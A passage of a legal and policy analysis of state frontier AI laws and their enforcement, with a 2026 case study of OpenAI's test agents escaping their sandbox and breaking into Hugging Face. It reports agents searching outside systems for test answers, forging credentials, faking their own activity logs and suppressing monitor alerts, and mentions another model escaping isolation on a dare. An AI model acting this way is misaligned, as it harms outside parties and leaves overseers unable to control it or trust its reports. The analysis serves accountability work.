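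The Illinois statute describes an audit of compliance, though Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls these audits "safety audits of frontier AI models". The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks, transparency reports and false statements, describe any "material deviations", and assess the developer's internal controls. A developer could pass by following a weak framework. Incident reporting is in a separate section, so the auditor would examine it only as far as the developer's framework covers it.

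"Substantially" and "material" are also open terms, and auditors will be the first to interpret them. If a developer promised four weeks of testing and did three, the auditor would have to decide whether the missing week was material. The law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Such standards exist for financial audits, but it is unclear what they would be for a framework on catastrophic AI risk. Latham & Watkins expects few qualified auditors at first, because traditional auditors may not know AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. The first few firms to do this work could greatly influence what compliance means.

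The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor, and the state has no power to approve or reject the choice, unlike the FTC under its newer data-security orders. An auditor that wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient.

Illinois requires the developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, whereas most FTC assessments have stayed out of public view. Competitors and the attorneys general of California and New York will be able to see how an auditor interpreted a similar framework.

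An unfavorable report does not in itself violate the Illinois act, but it could give the attorney general a list of possible violations and the developer's explanations for them. The attorney general is entitled only to the redacted version and would presumably need an investigative demand or a lawsuit to get the rest.

### How a developer can change its framework

Under all three laws, a large developer can weaken the commitments in its framework. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change, and the laws set no standard for the justification. By contrast, a company under an FTC consent order cannot change the order's terms on its own.

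In February 2026, soon after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its safety commitments to pause on its own even if competitors did not. Critics cited the decision in a November statement that called the company unsafe, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

The legal effect of such a change depends on where the developer made the commitment. If a promise to pause is part of the framework that SB 53 requires, California's attorney general can sue if the conditions for a pause arise and the developer continues anyway. Once the developer has removed the promise and published a justification, the attorney general can no longer enforce it against later conduct. If the promise appears only in a separate voluntary policy, the requirement that developers follow their own frameworks may never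 have applied to it, and the developer may not have to publish a justification for dropping it. Developers therefore have a reason to keep their most ambitious commitments out of the required framework.

The laws still impose some limits. A justification is a statement about how the developer manages catastrophic risk, so it must not be materially false or misleading. A developer that said new research had made a safeguard unnecessary, when its actual reason was to catch up with a rival, would take a legal risk. It could avoid that risk by admitting the actual reason. The framework must also describe how the developer updates it. If a developer wrote that its board must approve any weakening, and then skipped the vote, it would break its own framework.

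The 30-day period also means that a developer may have changed its framework internally while the public still sees the old version. If the developer broke a published commitment during that time, it could claim that the new version applied. An attorney general would want dated records showing when the company made the change, and could argue that only the published framework counts. The statutes do not resolve which version applies.

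The laws treat replacing a safeguard that does not work the same as dropping one because it is costly. The argument for letting developers revise their frameworks freely is reasonable for the first kind of change but weaker for the second. Safeguards go out of date, and a developer that could never withdraw a promise would make fewer promises.

### The compute threshold

The framework and reporting duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and fewer leading models may reach that threshold than legislators expected. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), chief science officer Jared Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 training operations. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

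If Kaplan's figures include everything the laws count, most of those models are not legally frontier models. Anthropic could deploy one without a transparency report and would not have to report a critical safety incident involving it. California and Illinois encourage but do not require developers to report incidents with smaller models. The definition of catastrophic risk also refers to frontier models, so it excludes dangerous models below the threshold.

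Anthropic itself would probably still be covered. The word "most" suggests that at least one Claude model exceeded the threshold, and under SB 53 a company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained, or started to train, such a model. Anthropic would then still need a framework, but the framework would only have to cover its frontier models.

The way the laws count training compute could bring some models back under them. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification that the developer makes to an earlier model. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. Neither stage reaches the threshold alone, but the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model is covered. Later updates to the same base model can also push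 the total over the threshold.

The laws are less clear about other uses of computing power. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model may get much of its ability from the larger one, but the larger model's training is not obviously part of the smaller model's "original training run". It is similarly unclear whether computing power used to generate training data counts. A developer could plausibly leave both out of its total, and an attorney general would have to persuade a court that they should be included.

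Outsiders cannot easily check which models exceed the threshold. Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank's analysis of SB 53, reported estimates that a few did. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, also from a think tank, stated that none did and that the threshold was several orders of magnitude above current models. An attorney general would need the developer's own records to settle this. New York may get some of this information in advance, because its AI office decides what developers' registration statements must include and could ask for training totals. The office must also publish a list of registered developers, which will at least show which companies consider themselves covered.

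The whistleblower provisions of California's SB 53 cover more models than the rest of the law. They define catastrophic risk in terms of any foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose model of any size. A safety employee at a frontier developer could therefore tell the attorney general about a serious danger from a model below the threshold, with protection against retaliation, even though the company had no duty to report it.

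An attorney general could also use a state consumer protection statute, which has no compute threshold, if the developer had misled its customers about a smaller model's safeguards. Some developers may write frameworks that cover all their models, and it is uncertain whether breaking a framework's promise about a smaller model would violate the AI laws. The attorney general could cite the developer's own words, and the developer could reply that the statutory framework concerns only frontier models.

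Changing the threshold in California will take new legislation. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust definitions by regulation, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that legislators removed this power, excluded models below the compute threshold, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The state's Department of Technology must instead recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027. It must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered and whether a developer could know this before training the model. A test based on measured capabilities would track the danger more closely than one based on computing power, but it might not give developers that advance notice.

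### New York's two offices

New York has divided the work between an office that writes rules and a unit that brings cases. The rule-writing office is Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), in the Department of Financial Services. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported in September that its first full-time employee was Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had led compliance at an AI security company. As deputy director, Gilman oversees the rollout of the RAISE Act. The state planned to start registering developers in November.

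DIGIT will receive incident reports and risk summaries, and the developers will pay its costs. It can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day on a company that operates a frontier model in New York without registering. From 2028 it must publish a yearly report with anonymized information about incidents and any changes it recommends to the law. Its power to write rules may matter more, because if DIGIT specifies what a framework must contain, a developer that leaves something out could hardly claim, as Wyndham did, that it was never told what was expected.

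Attorney General Letitia James announced the enforcement unit, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET), on November 17, 2026. Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, leads it. According to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), ASSET will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, develop policy proposals and provide technical expertise for other investigations.

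The unit also handles consumer privacy, cybersecurity and digital scams, and it will help enforce laws on chatbots' responses to suicidal users, chatbot features that may harm children, and intimate images made with AI. Those laws are likely to produce far more complaints from the public than the RAISE Act, because there are few large frontier developers and most of their risk assessments are confidential. ASSET may therefore develop its methods on consumer cases and apply them to frontier developers later. Its staff will at least have experience comparing a company's promises with its conduct.

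The division between the two offices makes it harder to keep guidance and enforcement consistent. The FTC both writes guidance and brings cases, so its staff can adjust one in light of the other. In New York, ASSET could bring a case on a theory that DIGIT has not endorsed, or DIGIT could accept a framework that ASSET considers inadequate. A developer whose framework DIGIT had accepted would have a sympathetic argument in court, even if that acceptance did not legally bind the attorney general.

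### California's first year

California's law has been in force since January 2026, but there is little public record of how it works because it exempts incident reports, whistleblower reports and summaries of internal risks from public-records requests. Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized reports on incidents, and the attorney general must publish similar ones on whistleblower reports.

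In September 2026 Newsom signed two California laws on auditing AI. SB 813 lets the state certify independent verification organizations to assess models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Neither law requires a developer to undergo an audit (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, an SB 813 audit will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability. The FTC's Wyndham order gave the company more certainty about the effect of a certified audit.

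Later that month, California Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) required officials to publish criteria for the verification organizations by May 1, 2027. Newsom also asked for advice on having these organizations work inside developers' laboratories and verify their frameworks, and on widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover more losses of control.

The resulting recommendations, which Newsom released on November 18, would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies instead of letting the companies set their own (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Developers would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, and officials could order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. An attorney general could sue a developer for falling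 below the state's standard as well as for breaking its own promises. The recommendations need legislation, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on it after taking office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

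## The 2026 AI agent break-ins as a test case

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Agents are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. Nobody had told these agents to attack Hugging Face. The damage was far less severe than the catastrophes that the state AI laws define, and California sued OpenAI in November under older, more general laws.

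### What the companies reported

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack software. It had left off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products to see the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model caused most of the trouble. The agents got out of the test environment and searched other companies' systems for the test's answers. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained "limited private data" and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset.

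Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. It rebuilt the compromised machines, brought in forensic specialists and advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face also said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

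An attorney general would focus most on what OpenAI knew before the break-ins. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and also found cases of forbidden internet access. On July 5, after agents caused an outage, the company opened a security incident. It fixed the problems it had found and restarted the tests. OpenAI writes that the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or see its significance.

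The company also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests on July 20 and announced this the next day. It later called the incident a "warning shot".

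### The states' response

The first states to act had no frontier AI law. In early August, Iowa led 15 states in demanding answers from OpenAI. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) describes the model as running "without reasonable controls or oversight", language close to the FTC's on data security. On August 24, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the state was investigating whether OpenAI's failure to ensure the safety of its products had violated consumer protection law.

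In September, 26 attorneys general, including those of California, New York and Illinois, asked Congress to regulate the AI industry immediately. Their letter cited the Hugging Face attack and later admissions by Anthropic and Meta that their agents had also reached the open internet and acted unlawfully. According to Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026), they wanted any federal law to include:

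- federal oversight of safety testing, with consistent benchmarks;
- government-led responses to incidents, with public findings;
- experienced people making critical safety decisions without pressure to maximize profit;
- international cooperation to pace AI development and prevent harmful superintelligence;
- no preemption of state laws, and full power for state officials to enforce the federal ones.

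California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served his own subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and that the company admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition law and public nuisance statute, but not SB 53.

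Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that an OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The FTC may act too. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, mentions reports in the fall that the agency was likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers.

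### Whether OpenAI had to report the incident

SB 53 was in force in July, so California could ask whether the break-in was a critical safety incident. The table is based on the assumption that the models exceeded the law's compute threshold.

| Kind of incident | What happened | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to model weights, causing death or injury | Neither company reported stolen weights or any injury | No |
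| Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes to pass | An unsupervised cyberattack, but nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | No |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt | No |
| Deception that subverts the developer's controls and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents forged credentials on OpenAI's network | Arguable |

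The research nonprofit METR found that agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion appears to cover only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI's test measured hacking skill. Agents had also begun misusing OpenAI's systems during training in May, before the July tests.

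Showing "materially increased catastrophic risk" is harder. An attorney general would quote OpenAI's own phrase "warning shot" and its comment that models are reaching a level where real loss of control is possible. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to cheat on a test and that nothing they did came close to killing anyone. A court could reasonably rule for either side.

California's emergency office has sided with OpenAI on this point. One of its deputy directors told legislators on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. He spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their detailed findings, so the office may not have known about the faked logs. Still, a judge would probably hesitate to penalize a company for not reporting an incident when the office that receives the reports thought it didn't have to.

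If the incident qualified, the 15-day deadline would depend on when OpenAI discovered it. Counting from July 20, the company had until August 4. If the late-May sightings counted as discovery, the deadline passed in June, weeks before anyone at Hugging Face was affected.

### Whether OpenAI broke its framework

OpenAI's statements do not establish whether it violated its published framework, but an attorney general could compare them with what the framework promised. The company has admitted that its monitors did not run on these tests. If the framework promised to monitor every internal test of dangerous capabilities, the state would have little left to prove. If it promised monitoring only for released models, the lack of monitoring would be embarrassing but not a violation.

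OpenAI concedes that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. It already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which it says it is now strengthening. A framework under SB 53 must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If OpenAI's framework committed it to following the response plan, the state could compare the plan with what staff did in May and July.

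The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but SB 53 penalizes breaches of the published framework. Breaking an internal rule is such a breach only if the framework adopts that rule. Under the unfair competition law, breaking an internal rule could still help show deception if OpenAI had told the public that it followed the rule.

The outside investigation is of limited use here. Mission Local reports that METR and its partner, Redwood Research, examined only the period from June 26 to July 13. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to assess how effective its safeguards were or how well it had responded. An attorney general would have to subpoena that evidence, and California complains that OpenAI mostly sent it public material and redacted messages.

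### Whether any statement was misleading

The statements most likely to have broken the law are assurances OpenAI gave before the attack. California alleges that OpenAI told the public its experimental tests took place under strict control and constant oversight. The company now accepts that its monitors were not running on these tests. Such a statement could violate SB 53 if it concerned how OpenAI managed catastrophic risk. The unfair competition law is not limited to that subject.

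Whether SB 53's good-faith exception applies would then depend on when the statement was made. An executive who praised the company's test controls in April could probably show that the belief was sincere and reasonable. That would be harder for a statement made in June, because one team had already seen agents on the internet. OpenAI could reply that the speaker did not know this, which would help establish sincerity. But the statement must also have been reasonable, and a court might expect an executive to check with the people running the tests before vouching for the controls.

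OpenAI's statements after the attack look easier to defend. In its first announcement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its benchmarks run in a "highly isolated environment". That claim is hard to defend on its own, but the same post explained that the models had got out. A week later, OpenAI reported "a small number of cases" in which models had used exposed credentials on other services. California now counts more than 80 losses of control, but the two figures may not measure the same thing, and OpenAI had said that a review was ongoing.

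OpenAI also wrote that the events did not affect "OpenAI customer data", which is consistent with the five customer datasets at Hugging Face because those belonged to another company's customers. The qualifier "OpenAI" is easy to miss, and Xinhua summarized the sentence as saying that the incident did not affect customer data at all. But a deception claim over this sentence would probably fail, because OpenAI disclosed elsewhere in the same post that agents had obtained private data from Hugging Face.

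California and OpenAI also disagree about how OpenAI learned that it had lost control. California says the company learned from Hugging Face. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alert on July 19 and that it then notified Hugging Face. Dated messages should show which account is right. If OpenAI's is wrong, the company made a false statement about how well its monitoring worked, at a time when it had strong reason to get the facts right.

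### Whether the testing was unfair

New York's definition of "unfair" closely follows the FTC's three conditions, and California courts have used those conditions as one of several tests in consumer cases.

Substantial injury is the weakest element. Hugging Face, a business rather than a consumer, bore most of the reported harm. Its users had private data exposed or spent time replacing tokens, and neither company reported any fraud against them. As in the BJ's case, the state would have to argue that a small harm to many people is enough. The state has an easier case on causation than the FTC had against BJ's or Wyndham, because the intruders were OpenAI's own agents, while those companies could say that they were victims of thieves.

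The second condition is that people could not reasonably avoid the injury. Hugging Face's users did not know that OpenAI was running these tests. The agents used some credentials that users had left exposed online, so OpenAI could argue that those users were careless, but that argument would not apply to anyone else.

The result of the cost-benefit step depends on which precaution the state picks. Turning on all of OpenAI's usual safeguards would have defeated the purpose of the test, which was to measure what the models could do without them, but monitoring would not have interfered with that measurement. OpenAI already monitored many training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents. One agent had also written that its attack was "arguably unauthorized", which monitoring could have detected.

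These figures are invented to illustrate the step. Suppose monitoring every such test costs $4 million a year, including delays. An ordinary break-in costs outsiders $20 million, made up of $17 million in clean-up and $3 million in lost time (200,000 users each losing half an hour, at $30 an hour). Without earlier warnings, monitoring cuts the yearly chance of a break-in from 10% to 2%. After warnings like those in May, it cuts that chance from 50% to 10%. There is also a 0.1% chance of a $5 billion disaster, such as an attack that disables a hospital network, which monitoring cuts to 0.02%.

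| What the court counts | Expected harm prevented | Cost | Leaving out monitoring is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary break-ins, no earlier warning | $1.6 million | $4 million | Not unfair |
| Ordinary break-ins and the rare disaster, no earlier warning | $5.6 million | $4 million | Unfair |
| Ordinary break-ins only, after warnings | $8 million | $4 million | Unfair |

On these numbers, a state with no evidence of earlier warnings wins only if the court counts the rare disaster. The LabMD litigation left open whether such an improbable harm can count as "likely". An attorney general would therefore do better to build the case on the period after late May, when the state's case does not depend on counting the disaster.

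OpenAI would object that the 50% figure relies on hindsight, because the team that saw the early activity had no reason to expect an attack on another company. The state would need internal messages from May and June to show how staff assessed the danger at the time.

California's nuisance claim avoids some of this. It concerns interference with rights that a community or a substantial number of people share, so the state does not have to show that OpenAI injured its own customers. But the court would also have to decide whether the interference was unreasonable, and would probably consider much the same evidence.

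### Notice of a duty to contain models

OpenAI might argue in its defense that no law specified how securely it had to contain a model during a test. Under Wyndham's reasoning, a company has fair notice if it could foresee that a court could find its conduct unlawful. OpenAI would have trouble claiming that it could not have foreseen legal liability, because it was running models it knew were good at hacking, with their safeguards reduced, and breaking into another company's computers is generally a crime when a person does it.

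How much containment the law requires is less certain and may differ for each precaution. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment, and the agents got past it through previously unknown flaws. In that respect, OpenAI resembles a hotel chain whose decent firewall is breached by a new kind of attack. But its decisions to restart the tests in July and to leave the monitor off look more like Wyndham's conduct after its earlier break-ins.

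Judge Ambro also relied on the FTC's published guide and its earlier complaints against other companies. OpenAI could point out that no comparable set of cases about AI containment existed in July 2026. The state would have to rely instead on what the industry knew. For example, KQED reports that in April an early Mythos model from Anthropic escaped from an isolated system after a researcher dared it to try.

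OpenAI can also argue from legislative history that if general laws already required adequate safeguards, no one would have needed a new one. California's governor vetoed a general safeguards duty in 2024, and 26 attorneys general asked Congress for new legislation less than two months before Bonta sued. Wyndham made the same argument about the FTC's requests to Congress and lost. OpenAI's argument would probably fail too, because SB 53 leaves other laws in place and the attorneys general's letter asked for much more than a containment duty.

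A vagueness defense is weaker still when the state accuses a developer of breaking its own framework. The law clearly requires the developer to follow what it published. Any doubt comes from words the developer chose, and courts often read unclear language against whoever drafted it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that SB 53 does not prescribe particular standards for these disclosures, so OpenAI was free to write its framework precisely.

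The exception is a word the developer took from the statute. If a developer promises "adequate" mitigations, echoing SB 53, and the state sues because they were inadequate, the developer can fairly say that the vague term came from the legislature. A judge might then refuse to impose a penalty unless the mitigations were plainly deficient.

### Two versions of a remedy

Suppose California wins and asks for a generally worded order: "OpenAI shall maintain reasonable safeguards to prevent its models from accessing outside systems during testing." This order fails LabMD's test. If the state later argued that reasonable safeguards include a separate network for each test, a judge could not determine from the order whether they do.

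A specific version could require OpenAI, in any test where a model attempts to hack software with reduced safeguards, to:

- run automated monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions;
- alert a responder whenever the monitor flags an attempt to reach a system outside the test;
- stop the test within 30 minutes of the alert, unless the responder has recorded why it was false;
- keep the monitoring records for three years.

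A judge could check each item against OpenAI's logs without hearing from rival experts, so this version should pass. The 30-minute limit is based on a rule OpenAI adopted for its most severe alerts after the attack, so the company would have difficulty calling the term unworkable.

OpenAI could comply with the specific order by running a monitor that rarely flags anything. The state could close this loophole by adding a performance test. For example, an outside tester might stage 100 escape attempts every three months, and the monitor would have to catch at least 95. The order could also become outdated quickly. Boone reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI found agents suppressing monitoring alerts and later published research suggesting that more capable models are harder to supervise. An order that relies on monitoring should therefore expire or come up for review within a few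 years.

A shorter alternative is to order that OpenAI's models not enter anyone else's systems without permission. A judge could easily enforce this, and it resembles the narrow order that Tjoflat seemed willing to accept. But it would make OpenAI liable even if the company had taken every sensible precaution, and the state could enforce it only after another break-in.

The August letter from the 15 states instead demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that led to the hack until the company had made a further showing, according to Insurance Journal. A judge can tell whether testing has stopped, but an order that let OpenAI resume once testing was "safe" would bring back the dispute between experts.

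### The penalties

Only California's frontier AI law was in force in July 2026. Suppose an attorney general proved three violations by OpenAI: one missed incident report, one broken framework commitment and one misleading statement. The table shows the maximum penalties, and what they would be if the same events happened again later. It assumes the second and third violations in a single case would count as "later" violations in New York and Illinois, which a court might not accept.

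| | July 2026 | During 2027 | During 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $3 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| New York | Nothing, not in force | $7 million | $7 million |
| Illinois | Nothing, not in force | $4 million | $7 million |

Illinois's figure is lower in 2027 because its framework duty starts a year after the rest of the law, which removes one of the three violations.

The total penalties depend heavily on how a court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control broke a framework commitment, California's maximum would be $80 million, and New York's would have been $238 million had its law applied.

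Bonta's suit seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 incidents as violations, the total would be $400,000. Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 actions by the agents, and counting each action would bring the total to at least $85 million. If the state instead proved that OpenAI had misled a million Californian customers (a hypothetical number) and the court counted each customer, the maximum would be $5 billion. A court is unlikely to go that far, but counting by customer would allow far larger penalties under the older statute than under SB 53.

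The suit also seeks restitution, any profits from the alleged violations and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models. By late August, the company had voluntarily paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run. A court order that kept such a run paused for months could easily cost OpenAI more than the $3 million in the table.

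## How frontier AI enforcement differs from data-security enforcement

The FTC turned a one-line ban into a working standard partly because of conditions it had not created. Breaches were common, nearly every company it accused settled, and banks and security professionals had already written down much of what sensible protection involved. Attorneys general enforcing the frontier AI laws have only some of these advantages, and the federal government is trying to limit what they can do.

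| | Data security | Frontier AI | Does the condition hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply of incidents | About three reported breaches a week in California alone | Many lapses, but few that clearly meet the legal definition | Partly |
| Defendants | Companies of every size, most with little reason to fight | A handful of very rich ones | No |
| Outside standards | Detailed payment-card rules and lists of controls | Developers' own frameworks, general guidance and an EU code | Not yet |
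| Visible harm | Fraud that banks and customers notice | Often only entries in a developer's logs | Rarely |
| Expertise | A large profession outside the accused companies | Much of it inside the developers | Partly |
| Pace of change | Some flaws stayed common for two decades | Risks and safeguards change within a year | No |

### Incidents and visible harm

Data-security enforcers can choose from hundreds of breaches, such as the 657 in the California attorney general's 2016 report, so they can pass over cases with doubtful facts and pursue companies that left an obvious flaw unfixed. They can also bring the same kind of case repeatedly, as the FTC did with SQL injection.

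Frontier developers also have many lapses, but few clearly count under the state laws. California's emergency office did not think even the Hugging Face break-in had to be reported. Ziosi and colleagues expect incidents in which models exploit unknown software flaws or enter outside databases to become more frequent and more serious, so there may be more cases to bring.

Even if AI incidents became more common, enforcers would learn less from them than the FTC learned from data breaches. A theft of ten thousand records is a small version of a theft of ten million, and much the same precautions prevent both. The same is not obviously true of an agent that breaks into a server to cheat on a test and a terrorist who carries out a biological attack with a model's help. The break-in can be evidence that a developer contains its models poorly, but it doesn't show whether the developer's filters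 would stop the terrorist.

Outsiders also see less of what goes wrong at AI developers. Banks noticed the counterfeit cards in the BJ's case, and Wyndham's guests complained about fraudulent charges. When an agent escapes its test environment and does no damage elsewhere, the developer may have the only record of it. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only about a third of the losses of control that California alleges.

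An attorney general can sue over a skipped safety test without waiting for an incident, but will probably need an employee's report, an audit or a subpoena to find out that the developer skipped it.

### A few rich defendants

In November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI to freeze frontier AI development (Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). The state laws may cover a few other companies, but the list is short. The FTC's data-security cases, by contrast, involved retailers, hotels, software makers and a delivery app, most of which could settle a first case without paying a penalty.

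At least one AI company has challenged state AI laws in court before any state accused it of violating them. In December 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block a California law on disclosing AI training data. A federal court refused a preliminary injunction and xAI appealed, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. In April 2026, xAI sued over the Colorado AI Act, which aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems, arguing among other things that key provisions were unconstitutionally vague. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) describes a further suit against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images.

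Wyndham and LabMD objected that the FTC's standards were unclear only after the agency had accused them of violations. By then, the FTC could cite years of complaints and settlements as examples of what its standards required. If a developer challenges an AI law soon after it takes effect, a court may have to decide whether the law is too vague before any attorney general has built up such examples.

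Szóka, Sayyed and Jung (2025), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, a think tank's submission to the federal government, expect AI companies to be less combative, quickly settling even suits without merit because they badly need clarity about their legal duties. That is plausible when a case is mainly about money, since a $1 million penalty is hardly worth a trial to any of these companies. An order that restricts how a company trains or tests its models could cost far more. Attorneys general may therefore find it easy to collect payments but hard to win the detailed terms that other developers would learn from.

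The FTC needed dozens of data-security cases to reach a large and varied group of businesses. Because there are few frontier developers, three similar settlements could cover a large share of the leading models, and a norm might form after far fewer cases.

### Outside standards

Card companies and banks lose money when a shop is careless with card numbers, so they had good reason to write strict rules for shops and keep them current. The FTC could use those rules in its order against Wyndham. The Center for Internet Security's controls, which California adopted as a minimum, are also specific enough for an assessor to check, for example by looking for old accounts that still work.

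For frontier AI, developers have written most of the detailed material on safeguards themselves. In 2025 METR, the nonprofit that later investigated OpenAI's break-ins, compared twelve companies' published safety policies. It found that the policies shared many components, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, model evaluations, protection of model weights and safeguards for deployment. But two developers that both set a threshold for biological risk can still disagree about how capable a model must be to cross it, or how well the safeguards must then work. An attorney general could cite the shared components against a developer that left one out, but they would be little help against a developer whose threshold was too lenient.

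Federal guidance is more general. The National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 for organizations of all kinds. It describes how to govern, map, measure and manage AI risks, but does not specify which safeguards a frontier model needs.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, comes closer to a shared standard. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to assessing severe risks, adopting mitigations and reporting serious incidents. The code is voluntary, Meta declined to sign it, and each signatory still decides much of what counts as acceptable risk. An attorney general could cite the code as evidence of best practice, and the argument would be most persuasive against a developer that signed it.

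The code could also be useful for models that the state laws don't cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' threshold. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fell below the state threshold, but some may well exceed the EU's. A state could not enforce its AI law over such a model, but in a consumer protection case it could compare the developer's conduct with its European commitments.

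Better standards may be coming. By May 2027, California must publish criteria for organizations that verify AI safety, and Illinois's audits begin in 2028. Attorneys general who bring their main cases after that could draw on both, as the FTC drew on the Safeguards Rule. Those who act earlier will have to rely more on each developer's promises.

### Expertise and speed

The FTC could find security experts outside the companies it investigated, but SB 53 relies on developers to design their own safeguards because they hold much of the relevant expertise, according to Ziosi and colleagues. Career moves since their report suggest that the pool of experts is small: one contributor has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI. New York's new enforcement unit will have to compete for experts from the same pool.

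How much technical expertise an enforcer needs depends on the claim. A competent investigator with access to the records can check whether a developer ran a test it had promised. Judging whether the test was good enough requires a specialist, and the developer will usually have more specialists than the enforcer.

Slow enforcement is a harder problem. SQL injection stayed a common flaw for nearly two decades, so companies could still learn from old cases. The FTC issued its final order against Illuminate more than four years after the breach. If an AI case took that long, the developer would probably have retired the model and replaced many of its safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues observe that in the year after SB 53 passed, several risks went from hypothetical to documented.

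California sued OpenAI about four months after the Hugging Face attack, so a state can move much faster than the FTC usually did. OpenAI's detailed public account of its own failures helped. Some precautions should also last longer than others. A particular filter may be obsolete in a year, but developers will probably need to monitor risky tests and follow up on warnings for as long as they run such tests.

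### The executive order against state AI laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order that calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and for action against "onerous" state laws until one exists. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the order assigned tasks to several federal agencies.

| Task | Latest known status |
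|---|---|
| The Justice Department challenges state AI laws in court | It set up a task force on January 9, 2026, joined xAI's Colorado suit in April and backed its Minnesota suit in August |
| The Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" laws | It missed the March 11 deadline and had published nothing by June 22 |
| Commerce makes states with such laws ineligible for some broadband money | It had not issued the policy by June 22 |
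| The Federal Communications Commission considers a national disclosure standard that would override state ones | It was still waiting for Commerce's list on June 22 |
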